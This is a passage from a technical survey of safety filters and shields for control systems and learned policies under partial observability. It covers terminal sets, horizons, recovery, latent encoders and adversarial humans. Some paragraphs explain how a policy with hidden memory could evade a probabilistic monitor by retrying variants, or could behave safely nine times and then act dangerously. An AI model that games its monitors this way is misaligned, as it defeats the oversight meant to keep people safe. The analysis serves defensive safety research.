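A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. The smallest version of the world with traps has 37 states, which gives up to 137 billion supports. With 257 states, the limit is about 10⁷⁷. Many of these supports can never occur, because all the states in a support have to fit the same observation, but the number that can occur can still grow exponentially with n.

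The algorithm by Junges and colleagues works backwards from the goal without listing the sets. It uses a solver for logical formulas to find simple strategies that lead to sets already known to be winning. This works for some models with billions of belief supports. The algorithm may miss some winning sets, in which case the shield blocks more than necessary but remains safe. In the experiments of Carr and colleagues, each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute, for models with 37 to 5,976 states.

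Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each part. The combined shield allows an action only if all the local shields allow it. The researchers stopped any computation that took longer than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

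| Task | States in whole model | Time for one shield | States per part | Time for shields by part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | Stopped | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Stopped | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

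For the 20 × 20 grid, the division reduces the upper limit from about 10¹²⁰ sets to about 10⁴⁴. The number still grows exponentially with the size of the largest part. The paper claims that the method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier ones. But within any one task, the state counts it lists rise by a factor of about five at most, though it gives no count for its largest whole model. Sheng and colleagues also computed shields by part, for a model with 1.2 million states, but their planner tracks only a sample of the possible states, so it can overlook one that leads to failure.

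Dividing the model can also leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose that room A belongs to one part of the model and room B to another, and that neither room has a sign. The local shield for the first part covers only room A and allows the left door. The shield for the second part covers only room B and allows the right door. Each room counts as winning for its own shield, so neither shield keeps the robot out of the set {A, B}. Once the robot is there, the two shields allow no door in common. The theorem on avoiding failure still holds, because the robot never takes a forbidden action, but it does not ensure that an allowed action always exists, as recursive feasibility does for the predictive filters.

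## How far ahead must a safety filter look?

A predictive filter has to look far enough ahead to reach its terminal set. With a perfect model, any horizon that reaches it gives the same guarantee, and a longer one only lets the filter accept more actions. Without a terminal set, a filter can look many steps ahead and still approve an action that makes failure unavoidable.

### Long horizons without a terminal set

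Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, so it needs 10 m and two seconds to stop. The filter makes one decision per second, and the task policy proposes to coast. The filter has no terminal set and only checks that some plan keeps the car off the wall until the horizon ends.

If the wall is 11 m away and the horizon is one second, the filter approves the proposal because the car will still be 1 m from the wall after coasting, even though it will then be too close to avoid a crash.

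If the wall is 18 m away, a two-second horizon fails in the same way. Coasting for one second and braking for another takes the car 17.5 m, so the filter finds an acceptable plan. A second later, the car has 8 m left and needs 10 m to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

Three seconds are enough, because they cover one step of coasting and the two seconds the car then needs to stop. The car travels 20 m in that time, so the filter does not let it coast at 18 m. The required horizon depends on the car and the road. If ice reduced the braking to 1 m/s², the filter would have to look 11 seconds ahead.

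The three-second filter works because a car that can avoid the wall for three seconds can also stop within that time. The filter therefore implicitly has a terminal set, although its designer never specified one.

For some systems, no horizon is long enough. Take the faulty battery cell from earlier, whose excess temperature T grows by a tenth at each step, but suppose that a sensor now measures T and that cooling can remove up to 1 °C per step:

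T(k+1) = 1.1 T(k) − u(k), with 0 ≤ u(k) ≤ 1

The cell fails if T exceeds 20 °C. At 10 °C, full cooling exactly balances the growth in T. At 10.01 °C, the cell will fail whatever the filter does, but under full cooling this takes 73 steps, so a filter that looks 50 steps ahead would accept this state. A longer horizon would reject it but still accept states just above 10 °C that take even longer to fail. With the terminal set T ≤ 10, a horizon of one step is enough.

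### Short horizons with a terminal set

A one-step filter chooses the admissible input u closest to the proposal u_p such that

f(x, u, 0) ∈ Ω

If the system is in Ω now, the definition of a terminal set guarantees that such an input exists, and applying it keeps the next state in Ω. For the car, Ω can contain every state with enough room to stop, s ≥ v²/10. With the wall at 18 m, the filter replaces coasting with braking at 0.83 m/s², which leaves the car exactly enough room to stop.

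Control barrier functions express this test as a number. In the convention of Wabersich and Zeilinger, a barrier function h is zero or negative in the safe set and positive outside it. From every safe state, some admissible input must keep h at or below zero, and from every unsafe state in a larger region around the safe set, some admissible input must reduce h. For the car, h = v²/10 − s is the stopping distance minus the distance available.

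Many filters of this kind also limit how quickly the safety margin −h can shrink. With the wall at 30 m, the car has a margin of 20 m. The set Ω alone would allow it to accelerate at 3.5 m/s² for the next second. If the margin can shrink by at most half in one step, the filter allows coasting but no acceleration, so the car approaches the wall more gradually.

A car's barrier function has to account for speed and braking power as well as distance to a wall. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) warns that a barrier function can classify a state as safe even though no admissible input satisfies the barrier condition. For example, if the barrier is only the distance to the wall, a car 1 m away at 10 m/s counts as safe even though it cannot stop in time.

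*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks to supply the missing part, which is the amount to subtract from the distance to an obstacle. For the car, this amount is the stopping distance. It can never be negative, so the predicted safe set excludes every obstacle that the robot has represented, however inaccurate the network is. But if the network predicted a stopping distance of 6 m instead of 10 m, the filter would approve states from which the car could not stop before the obstacle.

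### What a longer horizon adds

Computing a large terminal set is difficult. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit for exact methods at three or four state variables. A predictive filter can instead use a small, simple set and search for a path into it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes this as shifting computation from design time to run time.

With the car at 10 m/s and the wall at 30 m, the greatest acceleration that the filter allows for the next second is:

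| Horizon | Plan must end at a standstill | Plan must end with enough room to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | No plan exists | 3.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | −5 m/s² (full braking) | 3.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 0 (coasting) | 3.5 m/s² |
| 4 s or more | 3.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |

With the small terminal set, each second added to the horizon gives the policy more freedom until the horizon reaches four seconds, but the horizon's length makes no difference with the large set.

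The states from which the filter can find a safe path into Ω form its recoverable set. *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon* (2023) uses predictions of such paths to build barrier functions, with the predictive safety filter as a special case. Model predictive shielding needs less computation because it simulates one fixed fallback policy instead of optimising a plan, but its recoverable set then depends on that policy. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the filter will intervene much earlier than necessary.

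Looking further ahead can also make interventions smoother. The usual filter minimises only the next correction, which can cause chatter near a limit. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) simulate the task policy for several steps and minimise the sum of the corrections over those steps. On a small quadrotor, including ten steps in the sum instead of one reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The safety proof is the same for both versions.

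### Leaving out the terminal set

A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves would have to construct a new terminal set each time its map changed. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that practitioners often leave the set out for this reason, and that the resulting controllers still work well in practice. The paper's filter guarantees safety only for a finite period in the surroundings the robot currently perceives, so the next sensor reading may leave the robot without a safe plan.

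Some MPC controllers have guarantees without a terminal constraint, but their proofs depend on the cost. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, add M extra steps to an N-step plan and multiply their cost by a weight λ:

J = Σ ℓ(x̂(j), û(j)) for j < N, plus λ Σ ℓ(x̂(j), û(j)) for N ≤ j < N + M

Let V(x) be the lowest possible cost of M steps from x, before weighting, and let Ω be the set where V(x) ≤ β. Inside Ω, each step must reduce V by at least a fraction α of that step's cost, and λ must be at least 1/α. Outside Ω, every step costs at least d > 0. The theorem then guarantees recursive feasibility and convergence to the target from every state whose optimal cost is at most

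Nd + λβ

If the Nth state of an optimal plan lay outside Ω, all its earlier states would too. Its first N steps would then cost at least Nd and its tail more than λβ, which together exceed the limit. The plan must therefore reach Ω, even though no constraint requires it. A larger λ extends the guarantee to more starting states.

This argument doesn't work for a safety filter. The filter's cost is zero whenever it accepts the proposal, so there is no positive d. Nothing in the objective makes the plan end somewhere safe.

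Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, tested how much a terminal set helps an ordinary MPC controller. A simulated robot arm with 14 state variables had to move a heavy load around an obstacle with reduced motor power. The researchers used a neural network to approximate the largest possible terminal set. These are the shares of 100 runs without a collision:

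| Horizon | 0.24 s | 0.32 s | 0.40 s | 0.48 s | 0.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 53% | 70% | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| Learned terminal set | 80% | 81% | 84% | 84% | 88% |

The terminal set helped most when the horizon was short, but extending the horizon from 0.24 s to 0.40 s without a terminal set improved safety about as much as adding one, in half the computing time. The terminal set made a larger difference on a real arm with a 0.60 s horizon, where 8 of 10 runs with it had no collisions, compared with 3 of 10 without it.

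With an exact terminal set and a solver that always finds a feasible plan, there would have been no collisions at any horizon. But in 72 of the 83 failed simulations with the learned set, the failure began when the solver could not meet the terminal condition, although the arm was still inside the set. Wang and colleagues found that the network's output could change too abruptly for the solver. A larger safety buffer could make this worse, because it gave the solver a smaller set to reach.

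### How forecast errors grow

So far, a longer horizon has cost only computing time. With an imperfect model, it also makes the forecasts at the end of the plan less reliable. Suppose that the difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most L per step under the same inputs. If the initial estimate is off by at most e and the model adds an error of at most w per step, the forecast error after N steps is at most

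Lᴺ e + w (Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1)

This is the formula for an observer's error bound, with L and w in place of ρ and σ. With L = 1.2, e = 0.05 and w = 0.01, the bound is about 0.20 after 5 steps and 3.8 after 20. A filter that tightens its constraints by this amount may have no feasible plan left, so a longer horizon can make it reject more actions.

This calculation assumes that the system follows the planned inputs whatever happens. If a feedback law instead shrinks each deviation from the plan to 90% of its previous size before the next model error is added, L becomes 0.9:

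| Steps ahead | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback, L = 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 3.8 | None |
| With feedback, L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

*A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2025) uses a fixed set that the error cannot leave while the feedback law is active and the disturbances stay within their bounds. The safety margin is the same at every step, however long the plan is, but the filter has to reserve part of the input range for feedback. Feedback also cannot correct a deviation in a hidden variable unless later readings reveal it.

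*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves that a filter with a learned model stays feasible. The proof needs a terminal set that tolerates errors and an upper limit on the model's uncertainty at the end of the plan. Without this limit, the predicted state could be inside the terminal set while the true state was far outside it.

For learned filters without such a proof, engineers can choose the horizon by experiment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps in simulations with random action errors and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. The filter made the policy more robust at every horizon. A one-step horizon often failed under stronger disturbances, while a 50-step horizon could make the filter too cautious and sometimes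 reduced the success rate. A 25-step horizon gave the most consistent results, but these simulations are weak evidence about the best horizon for other systems.

### Terminal sets when part of the state is hidden

A hidden state makes a terminal set harder to find, because the same policy has to work for every state that fits the record. Suppose the car's speed could be anywhere from 9 to 11 m/s and its maximum braking anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s². Coasting for one second and then braking to a stop could take up to 11 + 11²/(2 × 4) ≈ 26.1 m, compared with 20 m when the speed is exactly 10 m/s and the maximum braking is 5 m/s².

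The designer also has to account for estimation error after the plan ends. A large terminal set might require the car to keep adjusting its braking for several more seconds, using future estimates. If the error can grow during that time, a margin that is large enough at the end of the plan may later be too small. The terminal set therefore needs an error bound that holds indefinitely, even if the plan covers only a few steps.

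A smaller terminal set can avoid much of this difficulty. Once the car is stopped with its brakes on, its earlier speed and exact braking power no longer matter, as long as the brakes hold. But the plan must be long enough for the slowest possible stop, which takes 2.75 s after the first second of coasting. With one-second steps, the horizon must be four seconds instead of three, and a longer forecast is more likely to be wrong. An aircraft has no such resting state in the air, so its terminal set might be a holding pattern, which is safe only while there is enough fuel.

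### Recovering when no safe plan exists

An unexpected gust or a wrong model can push the system out of the recoverable set, and the filter's planning problem then has no solution. The predictive control barrier function that Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced in 2021 handles this case by softening the constraints.

Let c(x) ≤ 0 describe the safety limits. At each planned step i, a slack variable ξ(i) ≥ 0 measures how far the plan exceeds its limit. The filter first finds the smallest total violation:

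h_PB(x) = min [α_f ξ(N) + ‖ξ(0)‖ + … + ‖ξ(N−1)‖]

subject to the model, the input limits and

c(x̂(i)) ≤ ξ(i) − Δ(i) for i < N, and h_f(x̂(N)) ≤ ξ(N)

Here h_f is a barrier function for the terminal set, and α_f is a large weight. The filter then keeps these slack values fixed and finds the input closest to the policy's proposal. Only the safety limits are soft, because slack cannot change physical limits such as a car's maximum braking force.

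With softened constraints, the filter always has a plan, but softening alone does not bring the system back to safety. Suppose the current state is within its limits, but the plan exceeds a limit by 0.3 three steps from now. After one step, the same plan exceeds it by 0.3 two steps from now, so the total violation has not fallen. The margins Δ(i) prevent this by starting at zero and increasing along the plan, so the limit on each planned state loosens slightly as that state gets closer. If Δ grows by 0.005 per step, the slack falls from 0.3 to 0.295 after one step. When the plan cannot reach the terminal set, the decrease comes from h_f, which some admissible input reduces at every step.

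The theorem says that h_PB is itself a control barrier function. The system converges to the set where h_PB = 0, from which the original filter can again find a plan without breaking any limits. This requires that:

- the model is exact and continuous, the filter measures the full state, and no further disturbances occur;
- the input limits and the softened safety limits define closed and bounded sets;
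- h_f is a known, continuous barrier function whose safe set lies within the tightened limits;
- α_f is large enough;
- the system starts where h_PB is below a threshold, so that its planned final state lies in the region where h_f can decrease.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on a simulated car travelling at about 5 m/s, which had to stay within 2 m of the centre line. The filter planned 50 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead. The car returned to the safe set from all the starting states shown, which lay at the edge of the region covered by the theorem.

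The theorem guarantees convergence but does not limit the damage before the system recovers. For the car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the softened problem has a solution only because the plan is allowed to pass through the wall. The method is more useful for limits a system can briefly exceed, such as lane markings or a recommended temperature.

Because h_PB is a barrier function, it can also replace online planning. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) approximates h_PB with an explicit function for use in a filter. Long plans are then needed only to construct that function, and the filter can look one step ahead, but errors in the approximation weaken the guarantee.

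Didier and Zeilinger extended the recovery method to disturbances of bounded size. They tested it on a simulated car whose driver kept trying to steer out of the lane, while disturbances changed the car's heading by up to 0.5° per step. The filter planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead. It brought the car into the lane and kept it there, close to the edge. Both this version and the original need a measurement of the full state, so neither theorem covers a recovery that starts from an uncertain estimate.

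## Does the hidden memory of the wrapped policy matter?

Filters have to account for the hidden state of the environment, but the policy they wrap can have a hidden state too. A recurrent neural network carries numbers from one step to the next, a language model acts on the text in its context, and other policies store a plan or the seed of a random number generator. A filter can ignore all of this if it can replace any action the policy proposes. It has no such control over the environment, which includes other people. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, therefore divide the state into the state of the world, the internal state of the AI system and that of the person it interacts with.

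### Why the policy's memory drops out of the proof

Let m(k) be the policy's memory. The policy uses it to choose a proposal and then updates it:

u_p(k) = π(y(k), m(k))

m(k+1) = η(y(k), m(k))

The filter φ turns the proposal into the input that the system executes. If S is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, a correct filter satisfies

f(x, φ(x, u_p), w) ∈ S for every x in S, every proposal u_p and every admissible disturbance w

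This holds for every proposal, including any the memory produces, so the filter needs no estimate of m. It also needs none when x is hidden and it works with the set of states that fit its record, because that record contains the inputs the system executed.

The argument requires four conditions:

- The filter receives each action before the system executes it.
- Everything the policy does to the environment passes through the filter.
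- The fallback does not depend on the policy.
- The filter's observations are reliable, whatever the policy does.

The first two concern how engineers connect the filter to the system. Suppose a car's policy can flash the headlights without going through the filter. If a pedestrian takes the flash as an invitation to cross, the policy has changed the environment in a way the filter could not prevent.

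The proof assumes that the last two conditions hold. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) notes that existing filters rely on a backup policy that never uses the outputs of learned components, and considers this too cautious for tasks that need learned perception. But if the backup policy finds its stopping place with the same camera network as the wrapped policy, bad weather can cause errors in both at once.

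Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem covers any task policy, but their filter's monitor uses the same internal state of the AI system from which the task policy chooses its actions. The theorem guarantees only that this internal state never enters the region that the system itself classifies as a possible failure, so the guarantee does not cover hazards that the internal state leaves out.

### When the filter cannot substitute a safe action

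Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, study filters around AI agents whose proposals depend on their history. They call a state safe if, for every possible proposal, the filter has some intervention that keeps the system safe under every disturbance. If the filter can always use the fallback, a bad proposal does not make the system unsafe. Otherwise, safety can depend on the policy's memory.

In one example, a system has two safe states, 0 and 1, and the policy can propose "left" or "right". In state 0, left keeps the system where it is and right makes it fail. In state 1, the effects are reversed. The policy's memory never changes and makes it propose the same direction every time. The filter has only one intervention, which does not alter the result.

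A system in state 0 with a policy that always proposes left is safe forever. An analysis that leaves out the memory has to allow for both proposals in both states, so it finds no safe state. If the filter could choose the direction itself, both states would be safe whatever the policy's memory.

A proposal can also contain information that the filter lacks. In the earlier example, a robot has to find its charger from one of two identical rooms. If only the policy can read the room sign, and it always proposes the correct door, then a proposal to go left means the robot is in room A, and the filter can allow it. Zhong and Zhu prove that using proposals as evidence never weakens the achievable guarantee and sometimes strengthens it.

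However, the filter then needs a correct list of what the policy might propose in each state. If the policy misread the sign, the filter would let it send the robot down the stairs. In Zhong and Zhu's tests, the tool calls proposed by an AI model stayed within the assumed list in 428 of 450 episodes. The complete filter had no violations in those 428 episodes, but the guarantee does not apply to the other 22.

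### Filters that forecast the policy

Two quite different checks go by the name of model predictive shielding. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced the original, which simulates one action of the policy and then the fallback:

x̂(1) = f(x, u_p), and the fallback leads from x̂(1) into Ω within N steps without leaving X

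The other check simulates several actions of the policy itself:

x̂(j+1) = f(x̂(j), û_p(j)), with x̂(j) ∈ X for j = 1, …, H

Here û_p(0) is the current proposal, and the later terms are actions the policy has planned or the filter predicts. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a check of this kind with a learned model. The check accepts the planned actions if the predicted probability of failure stays below a threshold at every step, and otherwise switches to a prepared backup plan.

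Forecasting the policy can make a filter less restrictive, because a skilled policy may get out of situations that a simple fallback cannot. But the filter then relies on the policy to do so.

Suppose a car repeatedly drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its policy has a hidden counter. On the first nine approaches, the car coasts until the wall is 11 m away, then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 10 m. On the tenth, it accelerates at that point instead. The filter's fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², so it needs 16.7 m to stop the car. The filter makes one decision per second, and the car is now 21 m from the wall.

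| | One action, then the fallback | Forecast of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to coast at 21 m | Rejected, because the fallback would need 16.7 m and have 11 m | Approved, because the policy should stop within 10 m |
| Approaches 1 to 9 | The filter brakes early | The policy stops 1 m from the wall |
| Approach 10 | The filter brakes early | The filter rejects the acceleration, but its fallback hits the wall at 5.8 m/s |

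The filter that forecasts the policy detects the dangerous proposal on the tenth approach, but by then it has let the car get too close. The nine good approaches could not have revealed the problem, because a policy without a counter would have behaved exactly the same way.

An exact copy of the policy, including its counter, would predict the acceleration. For most learned policies, the filter would also have to reproduce the policy's random numbers and predict every observation it will receive, because both affect later proposals. The policy's memory is then part of the state that the filter needs.

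Bastani's theorem makes no assumptions about the learned policy. He tested the method on a cart that had to move while balancing a pole. The policy was trained on 200-step runs and was perfectly safe at that length without a filter. Over 1,000 steps, its measured safety fell to almost zero, while the filtered version stayed completely safe. The theorem requires a known, deterministic model and accurate perception, and Bastani leaves partial observation to future work.

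*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the approach to a learned model and requires each state to be recoverable with high probability. As in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, the uncertainty comes from the model, so the policy does not have to be predictable.

### Action sequences that the filter cannot interrupt

Many robot policies produce a "chunk" of several actions at once. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, the filter simulates 16 planned actions and the robot executes the first eight before the policy plans again. The policy can then replace the other eight, so the robot may never execute them.

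If a filter can intervene only between chunks, it has to treat each chunk as one large action. Let h be the number of actions that the robot will execute before the next check. The filter needs

x̂(1), …, x̂(h) ∈ X, and a working fallback from x̂(h), for every admissible disturbance

*RAIL* (2024) works this way. It checks every state the robot could reach during the next part of the policy's plan, and requires a backup plan from there. The policy's memory still doesn't matter, because the filter receives the whole sequence before the robot starts.

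Checking only every eight steps slows the car's reaction to its environment. At 10 m/s, the car travels 8 m in eight steps of 0.1 s. If an obstacle can appear just after a check, and the car needs 10 m to brake, it has to keep 18 m clear. With a check at every step, 11 m would be enough.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) avoid this delay by continuing to check up to 1,000 times per second while the robot executes a chunk. Each check covers a short piece of the planned motion followed by a stop. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed. The proof assumes bounds on measurement errors and on how fast nearby objects can move.

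### How a policy responds when the filter overrules it

Overruling a policy changes its next observation, and may change its memory and the actions it proposes. A worst-case guarantee covers those later proposals, but performance can suffer, as it did for the shielded planner in the fuel task.

Römer and colleagues measured how safety filters affect a policy's success in three simulated tasks with a robot arm. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs. With a control barrier function, which pushed the arm off its planned path, it succeeded in 4%. With their own filter, which slows the arm along the planned path, it succeeded in 69% or 72%, depending on whether the safety rule allowed gentle contact. They attribute the difference to the barrier function moving the arm into situations that were missing from the policy's training data. They also left velocity out of the policy's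 inputs, so that slowing the arm would not itself make those inputs unfamiliar.

Probabilistic guarantees are more vulnerable to a policy's hidden memory than exact worst-case checks, which let no unsafe proposals through. Probabilistic guarantees usually assume that proposals keep coming from the distribution on which engineers tested the filter. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of unsafe proposals in testing. A policy that remembers each rejection might try a slightly different version of the same action. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A policy that has learned what the monitor misses needs only one attempt.

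In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) makes a similar assumption for a self-driving car that interacts with a person, namely that applying the filter does not change the distribution of their joint behavior. Hu acknowledges that this may fail when the car's filtered actions strongly influence the person.

### Other people and agents with hidden intentions

A filter can replace the car's action, but not a pedestrian's. If a_o is the pedestrian's action, the condition for a correct filter becomes

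f(x, φ(x, u_p), a_o, w) ∈ S for every x in S, every u_p, every admissible w and every a_o that the pedestrian might choose

The pedestrian's possible choices depend on hidden intentions, so those intentions belong to the environment's state. The same person can be the wrapped policy for one filter and part of the environment for another. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for a human racing driver that needs no explicit model of the driver's intentions, because it can correct the driver's inputs. It would need some assumption about what the driver of the next car may do, because it can't correct that driver's inputs.

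The most cautious assumption is that other people may do anything physically possible. This can stop a robot from making progress, so many designers assume a narrower range of human actions. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, for example, holds for any task policy, but only if human actions stay within a predicted range.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows that range while the car is driving. In its main example, a person crossing a highway is either a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s in one direction. The car assigns a probability to each type and guards against the actions of every type whose probability is at least 0.2. If a type's probability rises above 0.2 again, the car resumes guarding against it. The safety analysis accounts for these future changes.

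The guarantee depends on what the researchers call the inference hypothesis, which is that the person's next action always fits at least one of the types the car still considers. They tested it in a small simulation, where they could calculate the policy almost exactly, and in a larger one, where they had to approximate it with neural networks. The larger one also included nine possible destinations. These are the shares of 1,000 runs that ended in failure:

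| Simulation | Does the person follow the hypothesis? | Car that narrows the range | Car that always guards against every type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Small | No | 3.3% | 0% |
| Large | Yes | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Large | No | 36.4% | 8.1% |

In the small simulation, the car that narrowed the range failed only when the hypothesis was false. In the large simulation, approximation errors caused failures even when the hypothesis was true. Guarding against every type also worked poorly there, with about 84% of runs ending in failure or running out of time.

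The person in the large simulation was an adversary trained to cause failures, and it learned to hide its type by alternating between walking and riding motions. In one run, the car steered left, which led the adversary to reveal that it was a pedestrian, and the car then passed safely in front of it. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, describes gentler ways to probe intentions. For example, a robot carrying an object with someone might turn the object slightly to prompt a clarifying response.

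Hu's 2026 study examined how often wrong inferences lead to safety failures in the same scenario. In 20,000 simulated runs with a filter, the person acted outside the inferred range in 475, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe, compared with about 0.5% of the other runs. Hu then used a classifier to exclude starting situations in which the inference was likely to be wrong. Unsafe runs fell from 438 to 107 in another 20,000, but 101 of the 107 still involved a wrong inference. The adversary's policy was fixed, so the guarantee does not cover every possible adversary.

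*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's next action as random, with probabilities that depend on the whole interaction so far, rather than dividing people into types. If the present state is safe, the filter aims to keep the system safe until the next step with a chosen probability. The guarantee therefore still depends on the person's memory through those probabilities, and the robot has to learn from data how large its safety margin should be.

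The person outside the filter can also be the user of an AI system. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave, the child may choose a metal one. A filter can change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl, but it cannot control which bowl the child picks up.

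## When does a hidden state make a safety guarantee impossible?

A filter can include a margin for a hidden variable only if something limits how far that variable can be from the value the filter uses. The observer-based margins of Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer need such a limit, and the faulty battery cell has none. Filters around learned policies have the same problem, though less obviously, because many of them never estimate the state. They assess safety only from the latent, a short list of numbers that a learned map called an encoder produces by compressing camera images or other readings. Any information the encoder drops is unavailable to the filter, even if a sensor measured it.

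### From the latent back to the system

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out when a certificate for the latent also holds for the real system. Let z = E(x) be the latent of state x. A latent model predicts how fast z changes, and a barrier function φ(z) is non-negative where the latent counts as safe. (Wabersich and Zeilinger use the opposite sign.) The controller chooses inputs for which, according to the latent model,

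dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

This is the familiar limit on how quickly a safety margin can shrink, with α setting the rate.

In reality, the latent does not move exactly as the model predicts. Let γ be the largest difference, anywhere in the operating region, between the true and the predicted rate of change of z, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The real system then satisfies only

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

Once φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ cannot fall further. A model error can therefore push φ at most Lγ/α below zero, and halving the error halves this bound.

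Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six variables, and the latent has three, which give the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. An unmodelled disturbance changes the controlled car's motion by up to 1 unit per second, φ has a slope of 1, and α is 2, so the margin is 0.5 and the filter enforces a distance of 5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars towards each other, and the controlled car still reached its goal without breaking the 4.5-unit limit.

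The theorem also requires that no unsafe state share a latent with a state that the barrier allows. This example meets that condition easily because the researchers chose, by hand, an encoder that keeps the relative position, so all states with the same latent have the same distance between the cars. In the braking example, a latent that kept only the distance to the wall would fail the condition. With the wall 11 m away, a car at 10 m/s can stop and a car at 11 m/s cannot, but both have the same latent.

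Even the condition on model error can be hard to meet. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, applied the theorem to a simulated quadrotor with 16 state variables that had to carry a hanging load through a gate. Their latent model's worst error was 2.46, which was too large to transfer any of their three barrier functions. Their filter evaluated each barrier for every state within the sensor error and got the quadrotor through the gate in all five trials. A filter that used only the best estimate succeeded in one of its five. More accurate sensors would shrink the set of states that a filter like theirs has to check, but would not help an encoder distinguish states that it maps to the same latent.

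*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) similarly transfers barrier functions from a simple hand-made model to a more complex system, subtracting a margin that grows with the mismatch between the two.

### A system that looks safe and is not

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, study what happens when safe and unsafe states share a latent. They call the set of all states with the same latent z a fiber. If h(x) measures true safety and is non-negative in safe states, a function φ of the latent is a certificate when

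φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach

Since φ has a single value on each fiber, it may not exceed the lowest value of h there.

Their main example has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. True safety depends on both:

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, with ℓ > 0

Suppose c = 0, so x₂ has no effect on x₁, and a is negative, so x₂ grows by itself. The latent model dz/dt = u is then exact, so its error γ is zero. The obvious barrier function, φ = 1 − z, satisfies the condition on dφ/dt for every α when the input is zero.

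Now start the system twice with x₁ = 0 and u = 0. In one run x₂ is 0, and it stays there, so h remains 1 forever. In the other run x₂ starts at 0.01. With a = −0.1 and ℓ = 0.5,

h = 1 − 0.005 e^(0.1t)

which is negative after 53 seconds and below −100 after 100 seconds. In both runs, z = 0 and φ = 1 the whole time. A different barrier function would not help. Any φ has a fixed value at z = 0, and h eventually falls below it.

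A monitor that receives only the latent and the inputs cannot detect the failure either, because the two runs produce identical records and any calculation based on those records gives the same answer for both. This is true even of a neural network with unlimited memory. A simple alarm that compares the latent model's forecasts with the latent values that follow never goes off, because the forecasts are perfect.

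The only remedy is to give the filter more information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped from the images, but not information the images never contained. Kim and colleagues showed on real hardware that a latent filter can fail when its observations do not reveal a quantity that safety depends on.

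The result of Lutkus and colleagues is consistent with this example. Every latent in the example corresponds to at least one unsafe state, so their theorem gives no safety guarantee here.

*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) examines systems in which the filter's own corrections make a hidden state grow without bound. In the two-variable system, by contrast, x₂ grows even with no control input.

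### What it takes to rule out every certificate

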